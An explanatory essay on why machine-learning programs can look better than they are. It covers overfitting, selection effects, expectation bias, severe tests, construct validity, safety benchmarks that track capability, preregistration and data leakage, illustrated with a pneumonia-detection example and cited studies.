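# How people fool themselves about success in machine learning, and how to test whether a learned program is useful or safe

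## Why a learned program can look better than it is

Machine learning produces computer programs from examples, instead of having a person write the rules. A fitting procedure adjusts the learned program until its outputs match a body of data or earn a high reward. Spam filters, credit scores, fraud detectors and the language models behind chatbots are all made this way. Somebody then has to decide whether the program is good enough to use, mostly by testing it.

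Suppose a hospital wants a program that spots pneumonia on chest X-rays. The builders collect several thousand X-rays that doctors have labelled as showing pneumonia or not. These are the training data. The program is a large formula with many adjustable numbers. A fitting procedure changes those numbers a little at a time so that the formula's answers agree more often with the doctors' labels.

The hospital, though, wants right answers about future patients. Researchers call this generalisation. Domingos (2012), in *A Few Useful Things to Know About Machine Learning*, treats it as the fundamental goal of the field, because new cases almost never repeat old ones. Even a spam filter that only records which of 100,000 words occur in a message has 2 to the power of 100,000 possible inputs. A program can match its training data by memorising it, so a match is weak evidence of generalisation.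 In Domingos's extreme case, a program answers "yes" to exactly the positive examples in its training data and "no" to everything else, so it scores perfectly in training but misses every new positive case. Milder versions, called overfitting, are common. For example, a program might score 100% on the training data and 50% on new data, when the same method could have produced one that scores 75% on both.

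Builders therefore keep some labelled examples, called the test set, out of training and use them only to estimate how well the program does on new cases. According to Domingos, the most common mistake beginners make is testing on the training data instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that many teams use to compare their programs.

Say the hospital's test set holds 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them from patients with pneumonia, and the program does this:

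| | Program reports pneumonia | Program reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has pneumonia | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Patient does not | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

It classifies 70 + 870 = 940 patients correctly, so its builders can truthfully report 94% accuracy. A manager who hears only that number would probably not guess that the program misses three in ten pneumonia patients.

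### Why errors get through

An auditor can check a payroll program against its specification, the written tax rules. Nobody can write down what pneumonia looks like in terms of pixels, which is why the hospital turned to machine learning. The labelled examples have to serve as the specification, and they cover very few of the possible cases. Domingos gives the example of learning a yes-or-no rule over 100 yes-or-no variables from a million examples. That leaves 2 to the power of 100, minus a million, cases whose answers are not in the data. A program can answer those cases only by relying on some further assumption, for instance that similar cases have similar answers. Such assumptions often hold in practice, but when one fails, an auditor has no written specification that would reveal the error.

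*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) concludes from this kind of problem that predictions alone, however impressive, never warrant trust in a model, partly because nobody can define a model's scope in a way that is certain to hold in the future. Even if that reason is right, a test set is still useful. A score on 1,000 X-rays is a fair estimate of performance on further X-rays drawn in the same way from the same patients, though it gives no information about whether next year's X-rays will be like those.

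Selection can also make a program look better than it is. Training is a search that keeps whatever scores better, and the builders run a second search when they try several designs and keep the best. Both searches keep anything that raises the score, including luck, whether or not it has to do with pneumonia. Domingos gives the example of 1,000 mutual funds, each with an even chance of beating the market in any year. A given fund has one chance in 1,024 of winning ten years in a row, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does so is about 62%. Likewise, when a team tries hundreds of settings and reports only the best one, the reported score is partly luck. If the team used the test set to choose, the test set has in effect become training data. Researchers can also select results this way across a whole project. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility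 Crisis* (2021) describes testing various ideas against a benchmark and publishing only the most promising, and notes that researchers can choose a metric or dataset in the same way.

People also tend to check a surprising result harder than one they expected. In *Cargo Cult Science*, a graduation address at the California Institute of Technology, the physicist Richard Feynman (1974) gave as his first principle that "you must not fool yourself—and you are the easiest person to fool." His example was the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan had measured it by watching oil drops fall, and his value was about half a per cent too low, mostly because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. In Feynman's telling, later experimenters got values a little above Millikan's, then a little above that, until they reached the correct one. When a result came out far above Millikan's, they looked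 for a reason to reject it, and when it came out close to his, they did not look so hard.

The history seems to have been less tidy than Feynman's account. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) notes that Feynman cited no source for it, and lists the published values. In units of 10<sup>-19</sup> coulombs, Millikan had 1.5920 in 1913, and an X-ray measurement gave 1.5924 in 1928. Two more X-ray measurements gave 1.5988 in 1929 and 1.6031 in 1931. The modern value is 1.6022. This looks more like a jump that came with a new method than a gradual rise. DavePhD, a contributor to the question-and-answer site Skeptics Stack Exchange, draws the same conclusion from a 1935 review, which described two rival values more than 7 parts in 1,000 apart. Feynman's description does fit one episode, in which Raymond Birge, who reviewed the physical constants in 1929, rejected the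 first high X-ray value and averaged the ones that agreed with Millikan.

Physics and psychology offer better evidence of uneven checking. In *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, Jeng describes how Nichols and Hull made the first quantitative measurement of the pressure of light and reported agreement with theory to within 1%. Later physicists found a wrong constant, logarithms to the wrong base and several unit errors in the analysis. Correcting these raised the disagreement to 10%. Jeng suspects that Nichols and Hull would have rechecked their sums if the mistakes had made the agreement look worse, which is plausible but a guess. Jeng also reports firmer evidence from the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who compared what human observers wrote down with what machines recorded across 21 psychology studies and roughly 140,000 observations. About two-thirds of the observers'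 errors favoured their own hypothesis, compared with the half or so expected from unbiased observers.

*A precision measurement of the muon decay parameter delta* (2011), a particle physics thesis, describes the variety that matters most for learned programs: people search harder for software bugs when a result disagrees with what they expected. If the hospital's builders had hoped for 90% and got 70%, they would spend the week going through the code, but at 94% they would more likely spend it writing the announcement. They would therefore fix more of the bugs that lower the score than of those that raise it, so even an honest and competent team ends up with errors that mostly make the program look better than it is.

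Physicists deal with this by hiding the answer from themselves until they have finished the analysis. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes an early case, in which the physicist Frank Dunnington waited until he was ready to publish before measuring an angle his result depended on. Hiding the answer can change the result a lot. Jeng relates that a group led by William Fairbank measured charges on small metal spheres and got −0.343, 0.001 and 0.328 of an electron's charge, just what free quarks would give. The group then added a secret random offset to the data, redid the calculations and removed the offset at the end. This time the charges were 0.189 and 0.253, which fit no major theory. Domingos suggests an easy equivalent for people who hire someone to build a learned program, which is to keep some of the data back and run the test themselves.

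### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo bases her account of good evidence on severe tests. By her definition, as *Confirming the Null* (2024) gives it, a hypothesis passes a severe test if the data fit it and if the experiment would very probably have produced a worse fit were the hypothesis false. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) gives the companion principle that data are not good evidence for a hypothesis when the test had very little chance of uncovering its falsity. A severe test of a learned program is therefore one that the program would probably fail if the claim made for it were false.

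A calculation using Bayes' rule and a prior probability shows how much this matters, although Mayo's own account uses neither. Suppose experience with similar projects suggests a 30% chance that a program like the hospital's is fit for use. Out of 1,000 such programs, 300 are fit and 700 are not.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 learned programs are fit, and all 1,000 take an easy test that fit programs pass 95% of the time and unfit ones 60% of the time. Then 285 fit programs and 420 unfit ones pass. Passing the test therefore raises the probability that a program is fit from 30% to about 40% (285 of 705).

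If unfit programs pass the test only 5% of the time, the same 285 fit programs still pass, along with 35 unfit ones, so about 89% of the 320 programs that pass are fit.

A pass multiplies the odds that the program is fit by the pass rate of fit programs divided by the pass rate of unfit ones. That ratio is about 1.6 for the easy test and 19 for the severe one. By far the best way to strengthen the evidence from a pass is to lower the second rate. Even if fit programs always passed the easy test, a pass would raise the evaluator's probability that the program is fit to only 42%. An evaluator can't tell the pass rate of unfit programs from a program's score, because a program can get 94% on either kind of test.

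Repeating an easy test on similar data helps less than one might hope, because a program that passed for a bad reason will tend to pass again for the same reason. Tests can also fail programs that are fit. Even the severe test fails 15 of the 300 fit programs, and a faulty answer key or a badly arranged test can make such false failures far more common.

Mayo's critics question where a figure like 5% would come from. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* objects that her account gives no general way to determine the probability of the data if the hypothesis is false. A program can be unfit in countless ways, each with its own chance of passing the test. *Confirming the Null* adds that for any theory one can construct a rival that makes the same predictions for the experiment at hand but different ones elsewhere, so on a strict reading no test is ever severe.

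In practice, an evaluator can meet the objection by naming the fault first. A test is severe against a particular fault, and the evaluator can often estimate how likely the test is to catch it, or even measure this by building programs with that fault. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) takes a similar approach. It treats the claim that an algorithm predicts the intended thing as a scientific hypothesis, picks one way the claim could fail (the algorithm does not distinguish the intended thing from some other one), and designs a test that algorithms with that fault will probably fail.

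Feynman gave a more everyday example in the same address. A researcher named Young wanted to train rats in a long corridor to enter the third door along from wherever he released them. They kept going to the door where the food had been last time. Young repainted the doors so that they matched, masked the smell of the food and covered the corridor to block the view of the laboratory, but the rats could still tell which door it was. He finally found that they were using the sound of the floor, so he set the corridor in sand. Each change was a severe test of whether the rats relied on one particular cue, but was almost useless for detecting the others.

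### The network that learned the weather

The best-known story about a learned program with a hidden fault concerns tanks. In the version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, told in 2008, the US Army wanted a neural network (a kind of learned program loosely inspired by the brain) to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of them, and tested it on the rest. It classified every test photograph correctly, but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

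The researchers in the story followed standard practice by keeping a separate test set and not training on it. But the test photographs had the same weather as the training photographs, so a network that recognised only the weather was certain to pass. A perfect score was as likely with this fault as without it, a ratio of 1, so it should not have changed anyone's mind about whether the network had it.

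The tank experiment probably never happened. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern collected several dozen tellings and found that almost every detail varies, including the decade, the number of photographs, whose tanks they were, whether the tanks were photographed in sun or cloud, and whether the program picked up on the weather or on how the film was developed. No version leads back to a report of the experiment. *Detecting Tanks*, another attempt to find the source, considered a promising military dataset but ruled it out because the story was already in print in 1992. In that printed version, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart called the story a "legend", but Hubert retold it in a book the same year without using that word.

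In Gwern's reconstruction, the tank story probably began with the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled attending a talk in the early 1960s about a network that detected tanks and suggesting that it might only have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that it had. Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall did publish work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in 1964, and Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their processing also appears to have removed overall brightness. No document links Fredkin's remark to their project, and a failure in a classified programme might leave little trace, so this origin is only probable. For decades, people repeated the story without checking it when they warned students to check what a network had really learned, though some said it might be apocryphal.

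Gwern would rather people stopped telling the story, because nobody can learn from a myth how common or serious the problem is, and real cases exist. One happened in the laboratory of the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich. His students photographed insects in alcohol, one species at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of what it was responding to showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich said that he had made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)".

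## Stating the claim before running the test

Before anyone can run a severe test, somebody has to make a claim that could turn out to be false. "The program works" hardly qualifies. If the hospital's program catches 70 of 100 pneumonia patients, its builders can say that it works, and if it catches 50, they can say that it works as a second opinion. The hospital could instead write down something like this, with invented numbers:

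> The program will classify chest X-rays of adults who come to our emergency department this winter with a cough or fever, about one in ten of whom will have pneumonia. It will flag at least 85% of those who have it and at most 5% of those who don't. The night-shift doctors who will use the program catch about 80% of cases unaided and wrongly flag about 5% of patients without pneumonia. We count a missed case as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If the program misses either target, we won't buy it.

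The program with 94% accuracy fails this test, because it catches only 70%.

Most of the detail in the claim stops people from reinterpreting the result later. If the hospital didn't specify which patients to test on, the builders could choose inpatients with advanced pneumonia, which is easier to see. If it didn't mention that doctors already catch 80% of cases, a program that catches 75% might sound useful. The users matter because a radiologist may dismiss a false alarm in seconds, while a junior doctor would order a scan. Only a trial in the department can show what they would do in practice.

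### Prevalence and the cost of each error

A program can be useful for one group of patients and a nuisance for another, even if it behaves in exactly the same way for both. In the hospital's test set, 10% of the X-rays came from people with pneumonia. Suppose the hospital then uses the program to screen people without symptoms, 1% of whom have pneumonia, and it still catches 70% of the ill and raises false alarms for 3.3% of the healthy:

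| | Test set, 10% ill | Screening, 1% ill |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Ill people caught | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| False alarms | 30 of 900 | 330 of 9,900 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 70% (70 of 100) | 17.5% (70 of 400) |
| Accuracy | 94% | 96.4% |

In screening, more than four in five alarms are false. Accuracy rises all the same, because the program makes fewer mistakes on healthy people than on ill ones and screening involves more healthy people. (Calling everybody healthy would score 99%.)

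If a share *p* of people are ill, and the program flags a share *s* of the ill and a share *f* of the healthy, the share of alarms that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The builders can measure *s* and *f*, but the buyer has to supply *p*. The calculation probably overestimates this share for people without symptoms, who tend to have milder disease that is presumably harder to spot.

The hospital also needs to decide how bad each kind of error is. Programs like this usually give each patient a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Suppose a lower threshold catches 90 of the 100 ill patients in the test set instead of 70, but raises false alarms from 30 to 110. Accuracy drops from 94% to 88%. The lower threshold is still better if a missed case is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, because it catches 20 more ill patients with 80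 extra false alarms. In screening, catching 20 more would mean 880 extra false alarms, so a missed case would have to be more than 44 times as bad. A hospital that considers a missed case 20 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore use the lower threshold in the emergency department and the higher one for screening. If it went by accuracy, which treats the two errors as equally bad, it would choose the higher threshold in both places.

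The machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff similarly criticized averaging accuracy across unrelated tasks. She wrote that botanists might be content with 80% accuracy at classifying irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or more.

### What a score measures

Even a precise claim can be about the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is named after. The hospital's labels came from doctors looking at X-rays, so the program's score measures agreement with those doctors. If they miss faint pneumonias, the program loses no points for missing the same ones. To claim that the program detects pneumonia, the builders would need evidence that the labels match the disease, which they could get by giving a sample of the patients a more sensitive scan.

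Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that measured scores M(F) for a set of programs F support an inference I only together with assumptions A. A test score supports an inference about further cases of the same kind if the test data are independent of the program, the data are drawn independently from a single population, and there are enough of them. Broader inferences need further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the intended inference, listing the conditions it depends on, collecting evidence for and against each, and then narrowing the inference to what the evidence supports. The hospital might begin with the claim that the program "detects pneumonia" and end with the claim that it "agrees with our radiologists about adults X-rayed on our machines".

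People often skip these steps because the name of the test seems to settle the matter. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". Such a name assumes what the researcher ought to demonstrate, and McDermott thought it would mislead the researcher most of all. He suggested calling the procedure G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it implements some part of understanding. Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, applies the term to benchmarks named "reading comprehension" or "commonsense reasoning". Her title quotes a headline in *Nature*, and she replies that a program can beat people on a benchmark named after an ability without beating them at the ability itself. An evaluator can use McDermott's remedy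 here too, by replacing "reasoning score" with "score on these 1,000 multiple-choice questions" and seeing whether the claim still sounds convincing.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object in particular to benchmarks presented as tests of general ability. The title refers to a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. One of their examples is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). Its creators collected 30 proposed tasks through an informal survey of colleagues, then cut the list to eight or nine, partly for practical reasons such as licensing. In 2021, a Microsoft model passed the human score on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, and the company called this result "an important milestone toward general AI".

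The museum comparison is a bit too strong, because it would also count against opinion polls, which can be informative without interviewing everyone. But a pollster can say which population the sample came from, and nobody has defined the population of language tasks that GLUE is supposed to sample. Raji and her colleagues think benchmarks work well for concrete tasks with a clear scope, and they don't want to abolish them.

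Few benchmark builders check construct validity carefully. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but 48% of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so these percentages are approximate. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

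One of its examples is the AIME mathematics exam, which bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles large numbers. Bean and colleagues judge that GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is generally valid for measuring school maths, but they have more doubts when people treat it as a measure of logical reasoning.

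Evaluators can also use data to test whether a benchmark measures the trait it is named for. Psychologists expect two tests of the same trait to rank people in a similar order, and tests of different traits to agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 53 language models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, but dropped eight of the benchmarks because their scores were unusable. Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as with one another. Bias benchmarks often agreed only weakly with one another, as did benchmarks of refusing harmful requests. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, scoring method predicted agreement better than topic did.

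The oddest case was BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is "not answerable". A model that associates strength with men will pick John, but a model that reasons poorly might too. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is also often the only bias figure that companies report with a new model. Desai and colleagues caution that they did not remove the effect of general ability, which could make all capability benchmarks look alike. They also note that "bias" may cover several unrelated things, in which case two good tests of it could disagree.

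### Safety scores that mostly track capability

A flattering name matters more when it contains the word "safety". Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether models do better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen or so ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then computed the weighted sum of those scores along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, and called it the capabilities score. Finally, they calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse, with a higher safety score always meaning safer:

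| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

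For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. By this standard, around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. A company could train a larger model, get a higher ETHICS score and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. On sycophancy, by contrast, the more capable models did worse.

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (lower is better), but this score also depends on accuracy. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so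 the more accurate model looks about five times better. Among the language models, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 0.20.

A benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models really do repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. But the correlation undercuts a developer's claim to have done something special for safety, and a developer who wants to make that claim should compare models of similar capability. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because a benchmark that measured nothing would also have one. They tested models from 2024 or earlier. Desai and colleagues included newer ones and also found that several kinds of safety benchmark, including ethics, were more closely related to capability than to each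 other.

### Rankings, and other ideas of success

Defenders of benchmarks can accept much of this and still say that a flawed benchmark ranks models in roughly the right order. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss this defence for ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark, where the ranking of models carries over to other image collections better than the scores do. Similarly, *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic bibliographic data, ranked 24 models on how well they identify what a text is about, and the order resembled the order on two collections of natural texts. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that models which score well on one benchmark for agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) tend to score well on other benchmarks. However, some of its comparisons involve only six or seven models, and the other benchmarks may share the same faults.

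Rankings can also change with the design of the comparison. *Position Paper* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of methods for predicting survival times in which almost any method, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank, depending on the datasets, the metric and the way of averaging. So the defence has to be checked case by case. Where it holds, the hospital can sensibly use a ranking to draw up a shortlist, but not to decide whether the best program on the list is good enough to buy.

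That is partly a disagreement about what counts as success. David Chapman's essay *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* argues that AI has borrowed its standards from at least six fields: science, engineering, mathematics, philosophy, design and spectacle. These standards conflict. A scientist wants to know why a program works, while an engineer wants it to solve a practical problem within limits on cost and safety. In Chapman's caricature, a typical AI paper applies a type of program to a type of task and gets "Z% correct". This result tests no hypothesis and may not solve a practical problem.

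Buyers are most likely to be fooled when they judge a program by how impressive its demonstration looks. Chapman imagines a 1950s television advertisement for an automatic dishwasher that cuts from a pile of dirty plates to a stack of clean ones. A viewer who had never seen a dishwasher might picture a robot with arms standing at the sink, and conclude that it could also change a baby's diaper. The advertisement is truthful, but it doesn't show how the machine works, which the viewer needs to know to guess what else it can do. Builders can also be fooled by their own demonstrations. Around 1970, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU held a very fluent typed conversation about a world of toy blocks. By 1986, according to Chapman, Winograd had concluded that the program only appeared to understand, and that he had fooled himself as well as the field.

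### What to settle in advance

Writing the claim down helps only if people can't quietly change it afterwards. Preregistration means recording a dated plan before running the test. The plan states the claim, the data, the metric, the rules for excluding cases and the result that would count as failure. *SHELF* includes such a plan and discloses that one result was already known when it was registered. On one version of the task, with a smaller set of models, the benchmark had agreed with the natural collections. Readers can therefore give that result less weight as a prediction.

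Herrmann and colleagues argue that most machine-learning research is exploratory but is treated as confirmatory. Typically, a team publishes a table in which its new method beats older ones. The team arrived at both the method and the comparison by looking at results like these, so the table doesn't properly test whether the new method is better, even though it looks like it does. Herrmann and colleagues base "most" on how researchers usually make such comparisons and on a long list of findings that later studies failed to replicate, not on a count, and they admit that nobody knows how much published work would fail to replicate. They want more neutral comparisons, in which people who know all the methods about equally well compare existing ones under a design fixed beforehand.

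Some researchers object that preregistration slows discovery, because a team that runs dozens of experiments a week can't register each one and a plan leaves no room for unexpected findings. Herrmann and colleagues, who have some sympathy with a version of this objection, take up a suggestion from psychology that a young science may not be ready for strict confirmation, and propose a rougher kind for machine learning. The objection is a good reason not to require registration during exploration, but it is much weaker against registering the final test, which for the hospital would mean writing about a page. The builders can try anything they like before they register that test, and can depart from the plan later if they say so and explain why.

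Even with a plan, people can still check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones, so blinding is worth adding. The physicists hid their answers behind a secret offset. An easy equivalent here is for a colleague to label the program's answers and the doctors' answers "A" and "B" and keep the key. The analyst then decides which X-rays are too blurred to count and debugs the scoring code without knowing which side benefits, and gets the key only when the analysis is finished.

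It is better still if the tester has no stake in the result. The hospital can follow Domingos's advice and run the test itself, but independent testing is harder to arrange for the most capable language models. As of late 2026, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and non-profits such as METR test some of these models, sometimes before release, but largely with access that the developer chooses to give. These testers have no product to sell, but one that hopes to be given access again still has some stake in the result. Anyone relying on an outside report should find out who chose the tests, whether the testers could have published a bad result without the developer's permission, and whether they tested the version released to the public.

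## Keeping the test data out of the program

The hospital's written claim is about patients the program has never seen. A test supports that claim only if the program and its builders got no information from the test cases, or from anything else that will be unavailable in the emergency department. Such information is called leakage, and it makes a test much less severe because it can let a program pass without having learned anything useful about pneumonia.

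### How leakage happens

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) divides leakage into eight types, ranging from having no test set to subtle faults in how researchers chose the test cases.

Some leakage happens while the builders prepare the data. They may rescale measurements, fill in missing ones, or copy rare cases so that the program sees more of them. If they do this before setting the test cases aside, the test cases influence the training data. Rescaling leaks only averages and ranges, but copying is much worse. If the builders make five copies of each pneumonia X-ray and then split the data at random, the same X-ray will often end up in both the training and test data, and the program can simply recognise it. Duplicates already in the data have the same effect, for example when two merged archives share images.

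Data from the same person can also end up in both the training set and the test set. A patient with pneumonia might have three X-rays in a week, all showing the same ribs and pacemaker. If two go into the training set and one into the test set, a program that recognises the patient will get the third one right. Whether this is an error depends on the claim being tested. A phone that learns its owner's gestures should be tested on its owner, but the hospital's program has to work on patients who weren't in its training data.

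Some features reveal the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. The hospital's archive might likewise record that a doctor prescribed antibiotics. That would be a good clue to pneumonia, but the record wouldn't exist yet when the program has to decide.

Finally, builders can train a program on records from later than the ones they test it on. If they randomly split five years of records, the program learns from 2025 patients and is then tested on some from 2023. In use, it will never have data from later than the patient it is assessing.

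Kapoor and Narayanan also count unrepresentative test sets as leakage. In one study of autism, researchers left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. This inflates the score, though others might call it a sampling problem rather than leakage.

A gesture-recognition system for rescue drones seems to have been tested on the same people it was trained on. Liu and Szirányi (2021) trained a network to recognise ten gestures from the positions of people's joints in video frames, and reported over 99% accuracy on both training and test data. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, points out that they filmed only six people and used 10% of the data for testing. Holding out even one person would have set aside about 17% of the data, so they very probably pooled the frames and split them at random. In that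 case the network had already seen everyone in the test set, often in nearly identical frames. A rescue drone has to recognise gestures from people it wasn't trained on, and the 99% accuracy is little evidence of how well it would do so.

Varga did not retrain the network on five people and test it on the sixth, so we don't know how far the accuracy would drop. Some of his other evidence is weak. He treats test accuracy above training accuracy as a warning sign, but this also happens in sound experiments, because software often averages training accuracy over a period when the network is still improving. In a follow-up, *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026), he gave the paper to six language models, and all six identified the split as the problem. But his prompt asked about leakage, and he didn't also test the models on a sound paper, so we can't tell how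 often they would report a flaw that wasn't there.

### How noise can look predictive

Leakage can happen even when no case appears in both the training and test data. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, 2009) describes a procedure that makes random numbers look predictive. A simplified version with coin flips shows why this happens.

Suppose a laboratory has blood samples from 50 patients, 25 of them ill, and records 5,000 features of each sample as high or low. Unknown to the laboratory, a coin flip decided each value, so no program can do better than 50% on new patients.

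The laboratory wants a shorter list, so it keeps the 100 features that best match the diagnoses, those that are high in ill patients and low in healthy ones. A random feature matches 25 of the 50 diagnoses on average, but it has a 1.6% chance of matching 33 or more, so about 82 of the 5,000 features should do so. The best 100 features therefore match at least 32 diagnoses each, and about 33.5 on average, or 67%.

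The laboratory then writes a program that calls a patient ill if most of the 100 features are high. For each of the 50 patients, about 67 of the 100 features, give or take 5, correctly indicate whether the patient is ill. The majority is wrong only a few times in 10,000, so the program looks almost perfect.

Cross-validation won't reveal the mistake if the laboratory applies it only after choosing the features. In five-fold cross-validation, the laboratory divides the data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until it has tested on every part. The accuracy would still be close to 100%, because the patients in each test part helped to choose the features. To reveal the mistake, the laboratory would have to choose 100 new features each time, using only the four training parts. Those features would match the remaining patients' diagnoses about half the time,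 so the accuracy would fall to around 50%.

### Leakage in published research

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers in which researchers had reported leakage in their own fields. These identified 294 affected papers across 17 fields. Their earlier preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), gave a total of 329, partly because it counted all 62 papers in a radiology review, while their later list counts only 16 of them. That list, on Princeton University's site of the same name, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields when they last updated it in May 2024. One review of legal research found errors in 156 of 171 papers.

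We can't estimate from these totals what share of all papers has leakage, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that had found errors. They regard the count of 294 papers as a lower bound, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. A paper with leakage may still have reached a correct conclusion. On the Princeton site, they say that nobody is immune and that Narayanan has made such mistakes several times.

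Kapoor and Narayanan studied research on predicting civil wars to see whether its conclusions still held once the errors were fixed. Several papers had reported that complex methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, were far better than logistic regression, a much older method that adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. From 124 papers, Kapoor and Narayanan kept the 12 papers that predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared all their code and data.

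Four of the 12 papers had errors, and they were the same four that claimed an advantage for complex methods. All four had appeared in leading journals. Muchlinski and colleagues filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Colaresi and Mahmood, and separately Wang, wrongly reused a dataset with values already filled in. Kaufman and colleagues used features that stood in for the outcome.

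Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and compared the methods again by AUC, the chance that a program ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In three of the papers, the complex methods now did no better than logistic regression. In Wang's paper, their lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01, even though researchers had designed the logistic models to explain past wars rather than to predict as well as possible. Leakage had inflated the scores of both kinds of model, but it had helped the complex ones more because they fit accidental patterns more closely.

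Nine of the 12 papers also compared programs without any measure of uncertainty. In one, the test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war, and an AUC of 0.85 had a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95. These problems remove the evidence these four papers offered that complex methods predict wars better, but they don't prove that complex methods can't.

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. They propose that authors fill in a model info sheet with 21 questions. The answers have to show that the test data did not influence training, that the program may legitimately use every feature, and that the test cases come from the population the claim is about. An author who had used blood-pressure drugs as a feature would have to defend that choice in writing.

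They report that the sheets would have exposed the leakage in all four civil-war papers. That is encouraging but not a severe test, because they already knew the errors. They also acknowledge that readers can't verify a sheet without the code and data, and that a wrong answer could falsely reassure a reviewer. For a buyer like the hospital, the sheet is mainly useful as a list of questions for the builders.

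### How large the errors are

A list of leakage types doesn't reveal which ones to worry about most. Roth (2026), in the preprint *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tried to measure this on 2,047 public datasets. Each is a table with a yes-or-no outcome, and the median one has about 1,900 rows and 18 features. Roth ran a correct procedure and a leaky one on the same data with the same five-fold splits, and recorded the difference in AUC. He groups the errors into four classes:

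| Class | What the leaky procedure did | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | Scaled, encoded or compressed all the data before splitting | −0.007 to +0.001 |
| Selection | Picked the best of 10 configurations on the test data | +0.040 |
| Selection | Picked the best of 10 random seeds on the test data | +0.045, or +0.016 in another experiment |
| Selection | Used the test data to decide when to stop training | +0.008 |
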